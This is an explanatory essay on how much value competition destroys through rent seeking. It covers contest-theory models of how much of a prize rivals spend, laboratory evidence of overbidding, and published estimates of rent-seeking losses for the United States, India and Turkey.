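# How much value does competition destroy? Evidence from economies, evolution and the prospect of many AI actors

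## What it means for competition to destroy value

Competition destroys value when rivals use up resources fighting over something that would have existed without the fight. For example, if two companies hire lobbyists to win the same government licence, only one can have it, and the lobbyists' time is used up whichever company wins. Economists study such losses under the name "rent seeking". Related work covers arms races, overfishing, rivalry between organisms and, more recently, the possibility that many advanced AI systems will compete for resources.

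The economic theory began with a puzzle about monopoly. In the 1950s economists started to measure the harm from monopolies and tariffs by the trade that these prevented, and most of their estimates came out far below one per cent of national income. Gordon Tullock recalls in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003) that the figures seemed implausibly small to a profession that had long denounced monopoly. In a 1967 article, he became the first to explain the puzzle by contest spending, arguing that the studies had left out what firms spend to get a monopoly and keep it. A firm that can earn a monopoly profit of $100 by investing $99 to force its rivals out will do so. Its books will then show a profit of only $1, so the harm will look tiny to anyone who judges it by the books.

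### Surplus, rent, transfer and dissipation

Surplus is the value of what people produce or enjoy, minus the cost of the resources they use. If a passenger values a ferry crossing at 12 and it costs the company 5 to provide, the surplus is 7. The fare determines how the passenger and the company divide that surplus, but doesn't change its size.

A rent is a gain above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. If the ferry company would stay in business at a fare of 5 and charges 9, 4 of the fare is rent. Rents attract rivals because their holders earn more than the same effort would earn elsewhere. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, describe a rent as a privileged benefit and emphasize whether others can contest it. If nobody can take a rent from its holder, and nobody believes they can, nobody will fight over it.

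A transfer moves value from one party to another without destroying it. When a fare rises from 8 to 9, a passenger who still travels loses 1 and the company gains 1. Rent dissipation occurs when rivals use up a rent through the resources they spend competing for it.

Theft shows how a transfer and a loss can come out of the same event. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, points out that a thief does not restrict anyone's output, yet the chance to steal draws people into thieving and householders into guarding their property, and all that effort had other uses. Cowen and Tabarrok, in *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*, write out the sum for the thief's side. The victim loses goods worth C, the thief gains C, and the thief's time and tools, which would have earned L in other work, are gone:

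C − C + L = L

If anyone can take up thieving, people will do so until it pays no better than other jobs. L then equals C, and the total waste is the value of the stolen goods plus the victims' spending on locks. Hillman and Long stress that the waste comes before the theft. Thieves plan and prepare before anyone knows which of them will succeed, and the theft itself only transfers the goods.

### Three firms and one prize

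Take a ferry route that earns 100 a year above all its costs, and three firms that want the 100.

One firm cuts its fares until the 100 is gone, and passengers keep the money. Another pays the government 100 at auction for the exclusive right to run the route. Fares stay high, but the treasury has 100 to spend or use to cut taxes. The third learns that the transport minister will choose the operator, so it spends 100 on lawyers, consultants and trips to the capital. It wins the route, fares stay high, and the treasury gets nothing.

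| How the firm competes | Firm's net gain | Passengers' gain | Treasury's gain | Resources used up | Surplus left from the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts its fares | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Buys the licence at auction | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Lobbies for the licence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An auditor who saw only the firms' books would find the same zero three times.

Lobbying destroys value even though the money spent on it is also a transfer, to the lawyers. The lawyers give up working time in return, and another client would have paid about 100 for that time. So neither the lawyers nor the firm is better off, and the other client's contracts remain undrafted.

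When fares are high, some travellers stay at home even though they would have paid enough to cover the cost of their crossing. This is the deadweight loss of monopoly, which the early studies measured. Hillman and Long treat it separately from the resources that rivals spend on the contest. The table leaves it out because it is the same whether the firm bought its licence or lobbied for it.

Posner used this reasoning to defend a proposal to auction American television licences, which the regulator awarded to whichever applicant made the best case at a hearing. With an auction, the money spent on hearings would go to the public instead. But a bidder would be willing to spend real resources on rigging the auction, up to the sum it would otherwise have to pay, and Posner relies on legal penalties to prevent that.

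Economists classify bribes in different ways. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, treats a bribe as a transfer and so not as part of the cost of rent seeking. Posner had already considered the competition for the posts in which officials collect bribes. Krueger, who gave the field its name, had too. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* describes candidates who acquire extra education, or accept unemployment, while they try for a government appointment. These positions are compatible, because the cash is a transfer but the years people spend trying to qualify for it are a cost.

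All three ferry firms are competing in the ordinary sense of the word. Tollison distinguishes them by what their effort yields. Profit seeking creates new products or moves resources to better uses, while rent seeking pursues transfers. A rule change can shift the same companies from one to the other. Posner gives the example of US airlines when a federal board kept fares above the competitive level. The airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on service until their costs rose to match the fares and the extra profit was gone.

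Rent seeking can also look like ordinary investment. Where a government hands out import licences in proportion to factory capacity, Krueger notes, a firm may gain by building plant it does not need. The extra plant adds capacity without raising output. In Turkey, according to Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*, exporters shipped stones and dumped them overboard to collect export subsidies.

Price-cutting and lobbying are both forms of competition, but they are at opposite ends of the table. A claim that competition destroys a tenth or a third of value therefore has no definite meaning without a stated mechanism.

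### A share of what, compared with what

Every estimate also rests on a choice of denominator, a choice of baseline and a decision about useful by-products.

The waste from competition can be expressed as a share of the prize, of the sector's surplus (or its revenue, which is easier to observe) or of everything the economy produces, and the percentage varies widely with the choice. Posner assumed that firms spend the whole of a monopoly profit on winning it, which is a loss of 100 per cent of the prize. With the deadweight loss added, the cost averaged 20.4 per cent of revenue across six regulated American industries. Sectors with regulation of this general kind produced about 17 per cent of national output. Posner supposed that half of that came from markets resembling his six, which put the loss at 1.7 per cent of gross national product (GNP).

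Specialists, too, sometimes mistake the size of a prize for the size of the loss from competing for it. Krueger estimated the rents from Indian economic controls at 7.3 per cent of national income in 1964, and wrote that such a figure measures a loss if one believes people compete for the rents. Henderson, the editor of an economics encyclopedia, notes that Krueger did not try to estimate what percentage of the rents competition dissipated. Yet Tollison reports the 7 per cent as output "wasted in rent seeking".

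The size of a loss depends on which alternative the analyst compares it with. Suppose the lobbying contest for the ferry route consumed 60 instead of 100. Compared with the same monopoly and no contest, the loss is 60. Under perfect coordination, the fare would also fall to cost, and the travellers who now stay at home would cross. If their absence costs 15, the loss compared with perfect coordination is 75. Compared with the best rule a government could actually put into practice, say an auction that costs 10 to run and police, the loss is 50.

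Tollison argues for the last of these baselines, the feasible one, using the example of a door lock. A lock would be waste in a world without thieves, but where thieves exist it protects property and makes it more productive. It then counts as waste only if some workable reform would free the resources for a better use. He suspects that the cost of rent seeking is low on this measure, because the people who make their living from it will resist reform.

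The no-contest baseline is more informative for measuring how much value competition destroys. Counting only the losses that a known rule could prevent is a defensible way to advise a legislature, but a ruinous contest that nobody knows how to stop would then count as no loss, and the measured waste would jump when somebody invented a better rule.

By-products are the useful things a contest creates. If a lobbyist takes a regulator out to dinner, Tollison subtracts the value the regulator places on the meal from what it cost. A dinner that cost 200, and for which the regulator would have paid 120, leaves a loss of 80. Posner's airline passengers likewise got better service. It was worth something to them, but less than it cost, since otherwise the airlines would have offered it even without monopoly pricing. In another of Tollison's cases, siblings who compete for an inheritance provide services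 to their parents.

### From the prize to the whole economy

Four quantities are enough to extend the analysis of a contest over one prize to an estimate of the total loss in an economy, or in any other system in which rivals compete.

- The contested share, s, is the part of all value that rivals can gain by contest.
- The dissipation ratio, d, is total spending by all contestants divided by the value of the prize.
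- The by-product, b, is the useful output that this spending happens to create, per unit of the prize.
- The outside harm, h, is the damage that the contest does to a shared resource or to third parties, as a share of all value.

The identity is then:

net loss as a share of all value = s(d − b) + h

If V is all value, the prize is worth sV, and rivals spend d times that amount to win it. Useful by-products return b times the prize, and harm outside the contest removes a further hV. The net loss is dsV − bsV + hV, and dividing by V gives the share of value destroyed, s(d − b) + h. In an economy with many separate contests, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each.

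"Spending" in d means resources used, so it excludes fare cuts and auction payments. It includes what the losers spend, which is easy to overlook. Posner imagines ten firms with equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, each willing to spend $100,000 to get it. The winner seems to have made a fortune, since it spent only a tenth of what it gained, but the ten firms together spent the full $1 million, so d is 100 per cent.

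Suppose the ferry route is in a region that produces value of 2,000 a year, and the route's 100 is the only prize in dispute. Then s is 5 per cent. Rivals spend 60 on the contest, so d is 60 per cent. Their spending yields 10 of something useful, so b is 10 per cent, and nobody outside the contest is harmed, so h is zero. The net loss is 5% × (60% − 10%) = 2.5 per cent of the region's output, or 50 out of 2,000, even though rivals spent 60 per cent of the prize's value competing for it.

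If the rivals had used up the whole prize and created nothing useful, the loss would have been 5 per cent. The loss cannot exceed the contested share as long as rivals together spend no more than the prize is worth and do no outside harm. If s rises to 50 per cent, with d and b at their original values, the loss is 25 per cent. A contest can therefore ruin a whole economy only if much of the economy is contested or if the fighting damages things that were not part of the prize. When b exceeds d, the loss is negative, meaning that the rivalry creates more than it consumes.

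These variables are hard to measure. Hillman and Long observe that outsiders can seldom see what rivals spend, and that winners tend to credit their own effort and competence. Early writers avoided this problem by assuming complete dissipation, which means that rivals together use up resources equal in value to the prize. On that assumption d is 100 per cent, so measuring the prize is enough to measure the loss. Hillman and Long warn that dissipation need not be complete, and how much rivals spend in equilibrium depends on the rules of the contest.

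### When spending misstates the loss

The identity treats each unit of spending as a unit of output lost elsewhere. This is a fair approximation when the people rivals hire would have found similar work at similar pay, but it overstates the loss when they would have been idle. In *On the social opportunity cost of unemployment*, Johansson and Kriström (2020) conclude that when an employer hires someone without a job, the cost to society is the value of that person's lost free time, rather than the wage. The unemployment benefit the worker loses and the tax the worker pays are transfers to the government, so they cancel out.

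Suppose the 60 in the ferry contest went to unemployed people who delivered leaflets and valued their free time at 20. Only 20 is then a real cost, and the other 40 is a transfer to them. After subtracting the by-product of 10, the region's loss is 10 instead of 50, or 0.5 per cent of its output. Johansson and Kriström add that work may also improve a person's health and skills, which would lower the cost further. The correction matters most in a slump. In better times, the lawyers and consultants who staff a lobbying campaign usually have other offers, so the output they would have produced elsewhere counts in full as a cost.

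Scarce talent can also make the amount spent on competing larger than the loss to society. If a star lobbyist charges 500 for work that takes time worth 200 in any other job, society loses only the 200, and the other 300 is a rent to the lobbyist. Posner makes this allowance for specialised resources in a footnote, though by his own logic such fees should also lead people to spend years training as lobbyists.

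When a contest occupies a large part of the workforce, it changes prices in the rest of the economy, and economists disagree about how this affects estimates of the loss. Krueger argues that if many rent seekers went back to farming, each extra worker would add less to the harvest than the one before, so the value of the rents overstates the food the country would regain. Cowen and Tabarrok argue that the usual measures understate the loss, because if all thieves became plumbers, plumbing would become cheaper and its customers would gain, in addition to the resources society saved.

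The two corrections are consistent once we specify which wage we use to value the work. Suppose the former thieves supply ten extra hours of plumbing, and the value of an hour to customers falls evenly from 10 for the first to 6 for the last. The ten hours are then worth about 80. Using the wage plumbers earned before the thieves arrived, 10 an hour, gives 100, which is too high. Using the wage afterwards, 6 an hour, gives 60, which is too low because it leaves out the 20 that customers gain. In a contest as small as the one over the ferry route, wages elsewhere would hardly change, so either wage would give roughly the right value.

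## How much of a prize rivals spend: contest theory and laboratory results

Contest theorists calculate the dissipation ratio instead of assuming that it is 100 per cent. They start from the rule that turns spending into a chance of winning, work out what each rival would spend under it, and add up the amounts. The total can be close to zero or close to the whole prize, depending on the rule and how evenly matched the rivals are.

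### The Tullock contest

Suppose that lobbying sways the minister who awards the ferry route, still worth 100 a year, but does not settle the matter. In 1980 Gordon Tullock proposed a simple rule for such cases. If rival i spends x_i, its chance of winning is

x_i^r / Σx_j^r

where the sum runs over all n rivals. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. At r = 1 the contest works like a raffle, in which a firm that buys 60 per cent of the tickets has a 60 per cent chance. At r = 2, a firm that outspends its only rival by three to two wins 69 per cent of the time.

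Suppose the rivals are identical and care only about their average gain, which economists call being risk-neutral. With a prize of V, each of them chooses x_i to make V × (chance of winning) − x_i as large as possible. One more unit of spending raises the chance of winning by

r x_i^(r−1) (Σx_j^r − x_i^r) / (Σx_j^r)²

In equilibrium no rival can gain by changing its own spending while the others keep to theirs. If all of them spend the same amount x, the sum is nx^r and the expression shrinks to r(n−1)/(n²x). A rival stops adding money when V times this equals 1, the cost of the extra unit. That gives

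x = r(n−1)V/n²

for each rival. Multiplying by n and dividing by V gives the dissipation ratio:

d = r(n−1)/n

With two firms and r = 1, each spends 25, so together they spend half the prize of 100. If one firm raised its spending to 26, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to just under 51 per cent, a gain worth slightly less than the extra 1 it spent. Ten firms would spend only 9 each, but 90 in total.

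| Number of rivals | Share of prize spent, r = 0.5 | Share of prize spent, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 99% |

The formula holds only while r is no greater than n/(n−1). Above that, rivals who spent what it predicts would lose money on average. With two firms and r = 3, for instance, each would spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, and either would do better by not competing.

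Tullock and others nevertheless discussed such cases as possible overdissipation, meaning total spending above the value of the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that this was a mistake. When r exceeds 2, two rivals have an equilibrium in which they choose how much to spend at random. Each rival can guarantee a gain of at least zero by spending nothing, so neither has a negative expected gain. The expected gains add up to the prize minus expected total spending, so total spending cannot exceed the prize on average. The published proof is for two players, but the argument works for any number, as long as somebody always wins and the players want only the money.

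### When the biggest spender always wins

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender wins and the losers don't recover what they spent. No fixed outlay can be an equilibrium. If both ferry firms spend 60, either can win the route by spending 61. If they push each other up towards 100, whichever expects to lose prefers to spend nothing, and the other can then spend less too.

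The rivals therefore have to be unpredictable. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, found that each of n equal rivals for a prize worth V spends x or less with probability (x/V)^(1/(n−1)). With two firms and a prize of 100, every outlay between 0 and 100 is equally likely. A firm that spends 40 wins 40 per cent of the time and breaks even on average, as it would at any other outlay in that range. Each firm spends 50 on average, so the two together spend an average of 100.

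On average, equal rivals together spend the full value of the prize, whether there are few or many of them. Risk aversion lowers the total, and so does requiring a minimum outlay to take part, according to Hillman and Samet.

Single contests vary widely around that average. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1997) calculated in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests* that equal rivals in an all-pay auction together spend more than the prize in exactly half of all plays when there are two rivals, and in about 44 per cent when there are very many. If two firms together spend 130 on a prize of 100, that is therefore not evidence that either made a mistake.

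Unequal rivals spend much less. Suppose the route would earn one firm 100 but a less efficient firm only 50. The weaker firm will never spend more than 50, so the stronger never needs to either. In equilibrium the stronger firm spreads its outlay evenly between 0 and 50, for an average of 25. The weaker firm stays out half the time and otherwise does the same, for an average of 12.5. Together they spend 37.5. For valuations v1 ≥ v2, the weaker firm takes part with probability v2/v1, and expected spending is

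(v2/2)(1 + v2/v1)

In this case, the weaker firm wins a quarter of the time, and the route then earns 50 instead of 100. That adds an average loss of 12.5 to the firms' spending, for a total loss of 50.

Inequality between rivals also reduces spending in a raffle. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, give a formula for two rivals whose money is not equally effective. If one firm's lobbying counts for four times as much per unit spent, the two together spend 32 per cent of the prize, compared with 50 per cent for equally effective rivals. This saving disappears in large contests, because the most effective type of contestant does nearly all the spending.

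### Entry, timing and stakes

So far the number of rivals has been fixed. If anyone can join, firms will enter until it no longer pays, and the cost of preparing to compete becomes part of the loss. In a raffle, each of n rivals expects to gain V/n² before subtracting the cost of preparing a bid. If preparing a bid for the ferry route costs 4, five firms will enter and spend 80 on lobbying and 20 on preparing bids, which together equal the full value of the prize, 100. If preparation costs 1, ten firms will enter and spend 90 on lobbying and 10 on preparation. A high entry cost can reduce the total loss. If preparation costs 12, a third firm would expect to gain only about 11 and so stays out, and the two firms that enter spend 74 in total.

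Cornes and Hartley prove that when entry is cheap, rivals use up nearly all of the prize's value, even in contests where spending looks restrained. At r = 0.5, for example, spending on the contest itself never reaches half the prize, but so many rivals enter that their entry costs consume roughly the other half.

Total spending also depends on the order of moves. At r = 1, three firms that choose their spending simultaneously spend 22 each, or 67 in total. If they instead choose in turn, and each sees what the earlier ones spent, the method in Hinnosaar (2018), *Optimal sequential contests*, gives spending of 36 by the first, 26 by the second and 17 by the third, for a total of 79. The early firms spend more to discourage the later ones, who cut back by less than the early firms add.

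The effect grows quickly with the number of rivals. Hinnosaar finds that five rivals moving in turn spend more in total than 24 moving at once, and that 14 moving in turn spend more than 16,000 moving at once. A few rivals can therefore spend almost the whole value of the prize, provided they can see what earlier rivals have spent. Laws requiring lobbyists to disclose their spending may thus increase the waste, whatever else they achieve.

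Many contests consist of a series of battles, such as American presidential primaries or a patent dispute in several countries. If the ferry route were awarded by a best-of-three contest in which each battle is a raffle, the two firms would together spend 33 on the first battle. In the second, the leader would spend 14 and the other firm only 5, because it would have to win twice more. A third battle would occur a quarter of the time, and the firms would together spend 50 on it. The expected total is 64, compared with 50 for a single battle.

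In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove that whether a long enough series of battles uses up the full value of the prize depends on how long a lead lasts. In a best-of-K contest, or in a tug-of-war that ends when one side is a set number of wins ahead, total spending stays below a fixed limit that is less than the prize, however long the contest. An early win counts as much as a late one under these rules, so a lucky start becomes a lasting advantage. The other side gets discouraged, and the leader can then win while spending little.

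Spending approaches 100 per cent of the prize when leads are fragile. This happens if the winner needs a long run of consecutive victories, or if a tug-of-war with a wide winning margin sometimes returns to its starting point at random. It also happens in what Deng and colleagues call an iterated incumbency contest, where one firm leads the market but shocks such as a new technology keep forcing it to defend its position against a challenger. The incumbent has a large advantage each time, but over many rounds it will almost certainly lose once.

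If a rival is almost certain to reach a point where its prospects are worth next to nothing, it cannot have expected to gain much at the outset, since it also had to spend to get there. If this is true of both rivals, neither expects to gain, so their spending must have consumed the prize. Deng and colleagues prove their results for two players and conjecture that the main lessons extend to more. In a technology race, some of the spending would also produce useful inventions, which would reduce the net loss but not d.

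The share of a prize that rivals spend may also depend on the prize's size. In the basic theory, doubling the prize doubles the spending, so d stays the same. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, drop the assumption that a prize twice as large is worth twice as much to the people who want it. If rivals divide the prize and the value of a share grows with the square root of its size, a prize 100 times larger attracts only ten times the spending, and d falls to a tenth of its earlier level. Small prizes can then attract more spending than their cash value and large prizes far less. This might help explain the Tullock paradox, the observation that lobbying budgets look tiny compared with what is at stake. The explanation is more convincing for a person, who values each extra dollar less, than for a company whose owners value every dollar of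 profit equally.

### When somebody receives the bids

Some results about selfish competition put the loss much lower, because the competitors make payments instead of using up resources. The "price of anarchy" compares the total value that self-interested players achieve in their worst equilibrium with the best total possible. In 2004 Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis studied users who bid for capacity on a network link and receive it in proportion to their payments. They proved that the loss is at most a quarter of the maximum value, provided that each extra unit of capacity is worth no more to a user than the one before.

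In the worst case, one large user values the whole link at 100 and a crowd of small users values it at 50, with each user's value proportional to the share it gets. In equilibrium the large user gets half the link and the crowd gets the other half. The total value is 50 + 25 = 75, a quarter below the best outcome, in which the large user has the whole link.

The users pay 50 altogether. If the link's owner receives the money, it is a transfer and the 75 remains. If the users had instead competed for the same shares with 50 worth of lobbyists' time, only 25 would be left. The bidding is mathematically the same as a Tullock contest at r = 1, so the equilibrium is identical, but the loss is three times as large when the 50 is spent on lobbying.

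### What people spend in experiments

Economists have tested these predictions in the laboratory since the late 1980s, mostly for the raffle form of the contest. In a typical experiment, participants compete in groups of four for a prize of 120 units of experimental money. Each participant receives 120 units, decides how many to bid and keeps the rest. A computer draws the winner, with chances proportional to the bids, and nobody gets a bid back. Participants then play again in new groups, often for 20 or 30 rounds. In equilibrium, each would bid 22.5 units. In one such experiment the average bid was 34.1, so the average group bid a total of about 136 units for a prize of 120.

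Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies and found statistically significant overbidding in 28 of them. The median rate of overbidding was 72 per cent, meaning participants spent 1.72 times the equilibrium amount. In the 28 studies, the rate ranged from 10 to 256 per cent.

Rivals can overbid without overdissipating the prize. Two rivals at r = 1 spend 50 per cent of the prize in equilibrium, and overbidding by 72 per cent raises this to 86 per cent, so together they still gain. For four rivals, the same overbidding raises spending from 75 to 129 per cent, a combined loss equal to 29 per cent of the prize. In general, n rivals lose money as a group once they overbid by more than 1/(n−1), which is 100 per cent for two rivals but only 33 per cent for four.

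The 72 per cent figure also combines groups of different sizes. Among the treatments Sheremeta lists, median spending is about 50 per cent above the equilibrium prediction for pairs and 90 per cent above it for groups of four, which would put total spending at roughly 75 and 140 per cent of the prize.

One of the experiments in the review, by Lim, Matros and Turocy, shows why larger groups overbid more. In equilibrium, people should bid 25 per cent of the prize when they face one rival, 19 per cent when they face three and 10 per cent when they face eight. They actually bid 33, 30 and 33 per cent on average. Participants hardly adjusted their bids to the number of rivals, and the groups of nine together spent almost three times the value of the prize.

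How much money experimenters give participants also affects their bids. In an experiment by Sheremeta with four players and a prize of 120, participants who could bid up to 60 bid 29.3 on average, and those who could bid up to 40 bid 21.0, which is below the equilibrium of 22.5. Random bids would have averaged 30 and 20. The participants' average bid depended heavily on a limit that should have made no difference, though they were not necessarily bidding at random.

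Sheremeta's regression across the 30 studies also finds more overbidding when there are more players or when endowments are larger relative to the prize. For two players with an endowment equal to the prize, it predicts overbidding of only about 22 per cent. Chowdhury and Marini (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*. They report that an earlier reanalysis found that overbidding rises and then falls as endowments grow, and their own model shows more overbidding in one-shot games than in repeated ones. These studies refine the pattern but do not independently confirm it.

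People also do not overspend under every rule. In rank-order tournaments, where the best performance wins and luck affects performance, average effort is close to the equilibrium. In the first contest experiment, by Millner and Pratt, pairs competing for $8 spent 56 per cent of the prize at r = 1, against a prediction of 50. At r = 3 they spent 84 per cent, which Millner and Pratt compared with a faulty prediction of 150 per cent. Baye and colleagues put the correct figure between 97.5 and 100 per cent, so these participants had underspent. The test was imperfect because players could keep adding money for a short time instead of choosing once.

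### Why people overbid

Mistaken beliefs about the other players cannot fully explain the overbidding. If a player's opponents together spend Y in a raffle for a prize worth V, the player's most profitable bid is √(YV) − Y, which is never more than a quarter of the prize. Average bids in the experiment by Lim and colleagues were 30 to 33 per cent of the prize, which is too high for anyone who wants only money, whatever they expect others to do.

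One alternative is that people make errors in their own bids, and that these errors reduce their expected profit only slightly. Suppose four players compete for a prize of 100 and three of them bid the equilibrium 18.75. If the fourth bids double that, their chance of winning rises from 25 to 40 per cent, and their expected profit falls only from 6.25 to 2.5. With a single draw each round, a player will struggle to notice the difference. Errors would also explain the effect of endowments, since a larger endowment leaves more room to overbid. Bids usually fall as participants gain experience, but they stay above the equilibrium.

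Another possibility is that people like to win. Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero, and more than 40 per cent bid something. Those who did also tended to bid more when there was money to win, though the correlation was a modest 0.31. Some of them may have been confused, or have felt that the experimenter expected a bid.

The size of the loss depends on which explanation is right. If winning is worth 72 to a participant on top of the 100 in cash, the true prize is 172, and a pair who spend 86 have used up half of it, as the basic theory predicts. If the extra bids are errors, the prize is worth only 100, and the 36 they spend beyond the predicted 50 is an additional loss.

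People may also care about doing better than others. In one experiment in Sheremeta's review, 67 per cent of participants behaved as if they cared about their relative payoff. Two players who cared only about the gap between their profits would each spend 50 on a prize of 100 at r = 1, so together they would spend as much as the prize is worth.

A fourth explanation, that people misjudge probabilities, fits less well. The usual estimates of this distortion imply that pairs should bid about 13 per cent of the prize, but they bid more than 25 per cent.

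Dividing the prize in proportion to the bids, instead of drawing a single winner, reduces overbidding. This result does little to separate the explanations, because sharing the prize both makes the game easier to understand and removes the thrill of winning.

### From the laboratory to firms and states

The participants in these experiments are mostly students playing for small sums, and there are good reasons not to apply the 72 per cent figure to a company or a government. Participants bid less when they have earned their endowment than when the experimenter gives it to them. They also start each round with fresh money, however much they have lost. Firms that spent 129 for every 100 they won would run out of cash unless investors kept funding them. States are less constrained because they can tax.

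The ban on bargaining may matter more. Contestants who are allowed to talk to each other usually agree to bid close to zero. Participants also learn to pay the other side to stand down, even without a binding contract, and many will agree to a coin toss instead of a contest. Firms and states have such options only in some disputes. Competition law forbids many agreements between firms, and no court can reliably hold a state to its promises. Where rivals can make a lasting deal, the usual experiment probably overstates what they would spend.

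It is less clear how results for individuals apply to firms and states, which are organisations. Two people who make a joint decision bid about 25 per cent less than individuals do, apparently because they talk each other out of mistakes. But Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports even more overbidding in contests between groups whose members each decide what to contribute. In theory, members should leave the effort to their colleagues, but they contribute generously to beat the other side.

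The experiments are a safer guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. Sheremeta reports that, as the theory predicts, total spending rises with the prize, does not fall as the number of contestants grows, and falls when rivals are unequal, and that people try less hard when luck plays a larger part. These patterns depend on incentives that firms and states also face, whereas the amount of overbidding depends on endowments, experience and the chance to talk, which vary between settings. Overbidding is also hard to check outside the laboratory, where researchers can generally see how well contestants performed but not how much effort they put in.

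## Estimates of rent seeking for whole economies

Published estimates of what monopolies, licences and other privileges cost a country range from about 0.1 per cent to 45 per cent of national output. The estimates differ mainly because economists counted prizes of different sizes. Hardly anyone has observed what rivals spent to win the prize, so economists usually assume the dissipation ratio.

### The triangle and the rectangle

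In 1954 Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly in American manufacturing cost about 0.1 per cent of GNP. He counted only the deadweight loss, a small triangle on a supply-and-demand graph. He treated the much larger rectangle next to it, the extra profit on the units that the monopolist still sells, as a transfer.

In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), Tullock quoted Robert Mundell's warning that low estimates of the losses from monopoly and tariffs would lead someone to conclude that economics had ceased to matter. If firms spend the monopoly profit on trying to win the monopoly, as Tullock argued, that profit is also a loss to society.

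Posner calculated the size of the rectangle using Harberger's assumptions of a monopoly price 6 per cent above the competitive one and a demand elasticity of 1, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in price cuts sales by about 1 per cent. Suppose customers buy 1,060 units at a competitive price of 100, and 1,000 units at 106. The rectangle is 6 × 1,000 = 6,000, and the triangle is half of 6 × 60, or 180, which is 3 per cent of the rectangle. If the triangle is worth 0.1 per cent of GNP, the rectangle is worth 0.1/0.03, or about 3.3 per cent. Together they come to 3.4 per cent, or about $40 billion in 1974.

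Small changes in the inputs greatly change this total. David Schwartzman had also estimated the triangle at 0.1 per cent of GNP, but with a price rise of 8.3 per cent and an elasticity of 1.5. The triangle is then about 6 per cent of the rectangle, and the total is only 1.8 per cent of GNP.

Posner took neither figure seriously. Harberger and Schwartzman had both inferred monopoly prices from unusually high profits, but a firm that has spent its monopoly profits on getting the monopoly shows only an ordinary return. The 3.4 per cent figure therefore rests on two conflicting premises: that the profits appear in the firms' books, and that the firms had already spent them.

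He instead used studies of individual industries that compared actual prices with competitive ones. Regulation had raised prices by between 11 per cent, for milk, and 67 per cent, for physicians' services, and he based his estimate that regulation cost 1.7 per cent of GNP on these figures. For manufacturing and mining, a larger part of the economy, he estimated only 0.6 per cent. American law forbids cartels in those industries, and secret ones seemed to achieve little. Even an elaborate and long-lived conspiracy among makers of electrical equipment had raised prices by only 8.8 per cent. He guessed that prices in the sector as a whole were about 2 per cent too high.

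The figure for regulated industries looks too low by Posner's own method. If air fares are 66 per cent above the competitive level, 40 per cent of each fare is rent. He puts the deadweight loss at half the rent, or another 20 per cent of the fare, so the total should be 60 per cent of revenue, but the 1974 working paper gives 20 per cent. Across his six industries, the rent alone averages about 32 per cent of revenue, which would make the cost of regulation at least 2.7 per cent of GNP. Some of that money bought passengers better service, so the net loss would be smaller.

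### Licences in India and Turkey

Krueger looked at countries where the government controlled far more of the economy. She estimated that rents in India in 1964 came to 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 per cent of national income. Import licences made up 10.3 billion of this. She cautiously valued the licences at 75 per cent of their face value, although a government committee had reported that they were worth between 100 and 500 per cent. At 500 per cent, import licences alone would have been worth 34 per cent of national income.

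She left out investment licences because she had no sound basis for valuing them. But she included some commissions and unofficial fees, such as 0.15 rupees for each railway wagon loaded. Those payments are transfers, so only the competition to receive them is a social cost.

Krueger's Turkish estimate came from price records covering about a tenth of the country's imports in 1968. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival, or 1,443 million after duties and landing charges, and sold for 3,568 million at wholesale. She allowed wholesalers a markup of 50 per cent for their normal costs and attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences, which were therefore worth more than two and a half times the goods' original cost. Imports were 6 per cent of national income, so the same ratio across all imports put rents at about 15 per cent of GNP. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed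 markup. If wholesalers had needed 100 per cent to cover their costs, it would fall to about 7.5 per cent.

The highest estimate, 30 to 45 per cent of GNP in 1980–81, is again for India. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) counts rents from controls on capital, goods and labour markets as well as on foreign trade, and approximates the cost of rent seeking by the value of the rents.

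These figures for India and Turkey measure the rents available, so they are estimates of loss only if d is 100 per cent. Krueger gave good reasons to expect competition for licences, but she wrote that it was difficult, if not impossible, to observe how competitive rent seeking was. If rivals had spent half the value of the rents, as two equal contestants do in the simplest contest model, Krueger's figure for India would fall to under 4 per cent and Mohammad and Whalley's to between 15 and 23 per cent.

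The estimates depend just as much on the definition of a rent. According to *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016), Keith Cowling and Dennis Mueller got high estimates for the United States and Britain by counting private firms' advertising as rent seeking. Some advertising only moves customers between rival brands, but some tells people about products they want. Counting all of it as waste sets the by-product, b, to zero.

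### Attempts to measure the spending

A more direct approach is to count the people who lobby. David Laband and John Sophocleus, and later Russell Sobel and Thomas Garrett, made estimates of this kind for the United States. Researchers have checked whether capital cities have more lawyers than other places, and more of the expensive restaurants and golf courses where lobbyists can meet officials. Hillman and Ursprung find this evidence useful but "limited and impressionistic".

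Such counts can be too high or too low. They can include a lawyer in a capital city who drafts contracts that make trade easier, and they miss a factory owner who travels there to ask for a licence. They are also little help in estimating d. *Loss Aversion and the Tullock Paradox* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) points out that Sobel and Garrett found a large total for the United States but did not match it to particular prizes, so we cannot tell what share of the prizes' value the lobbyists spent.

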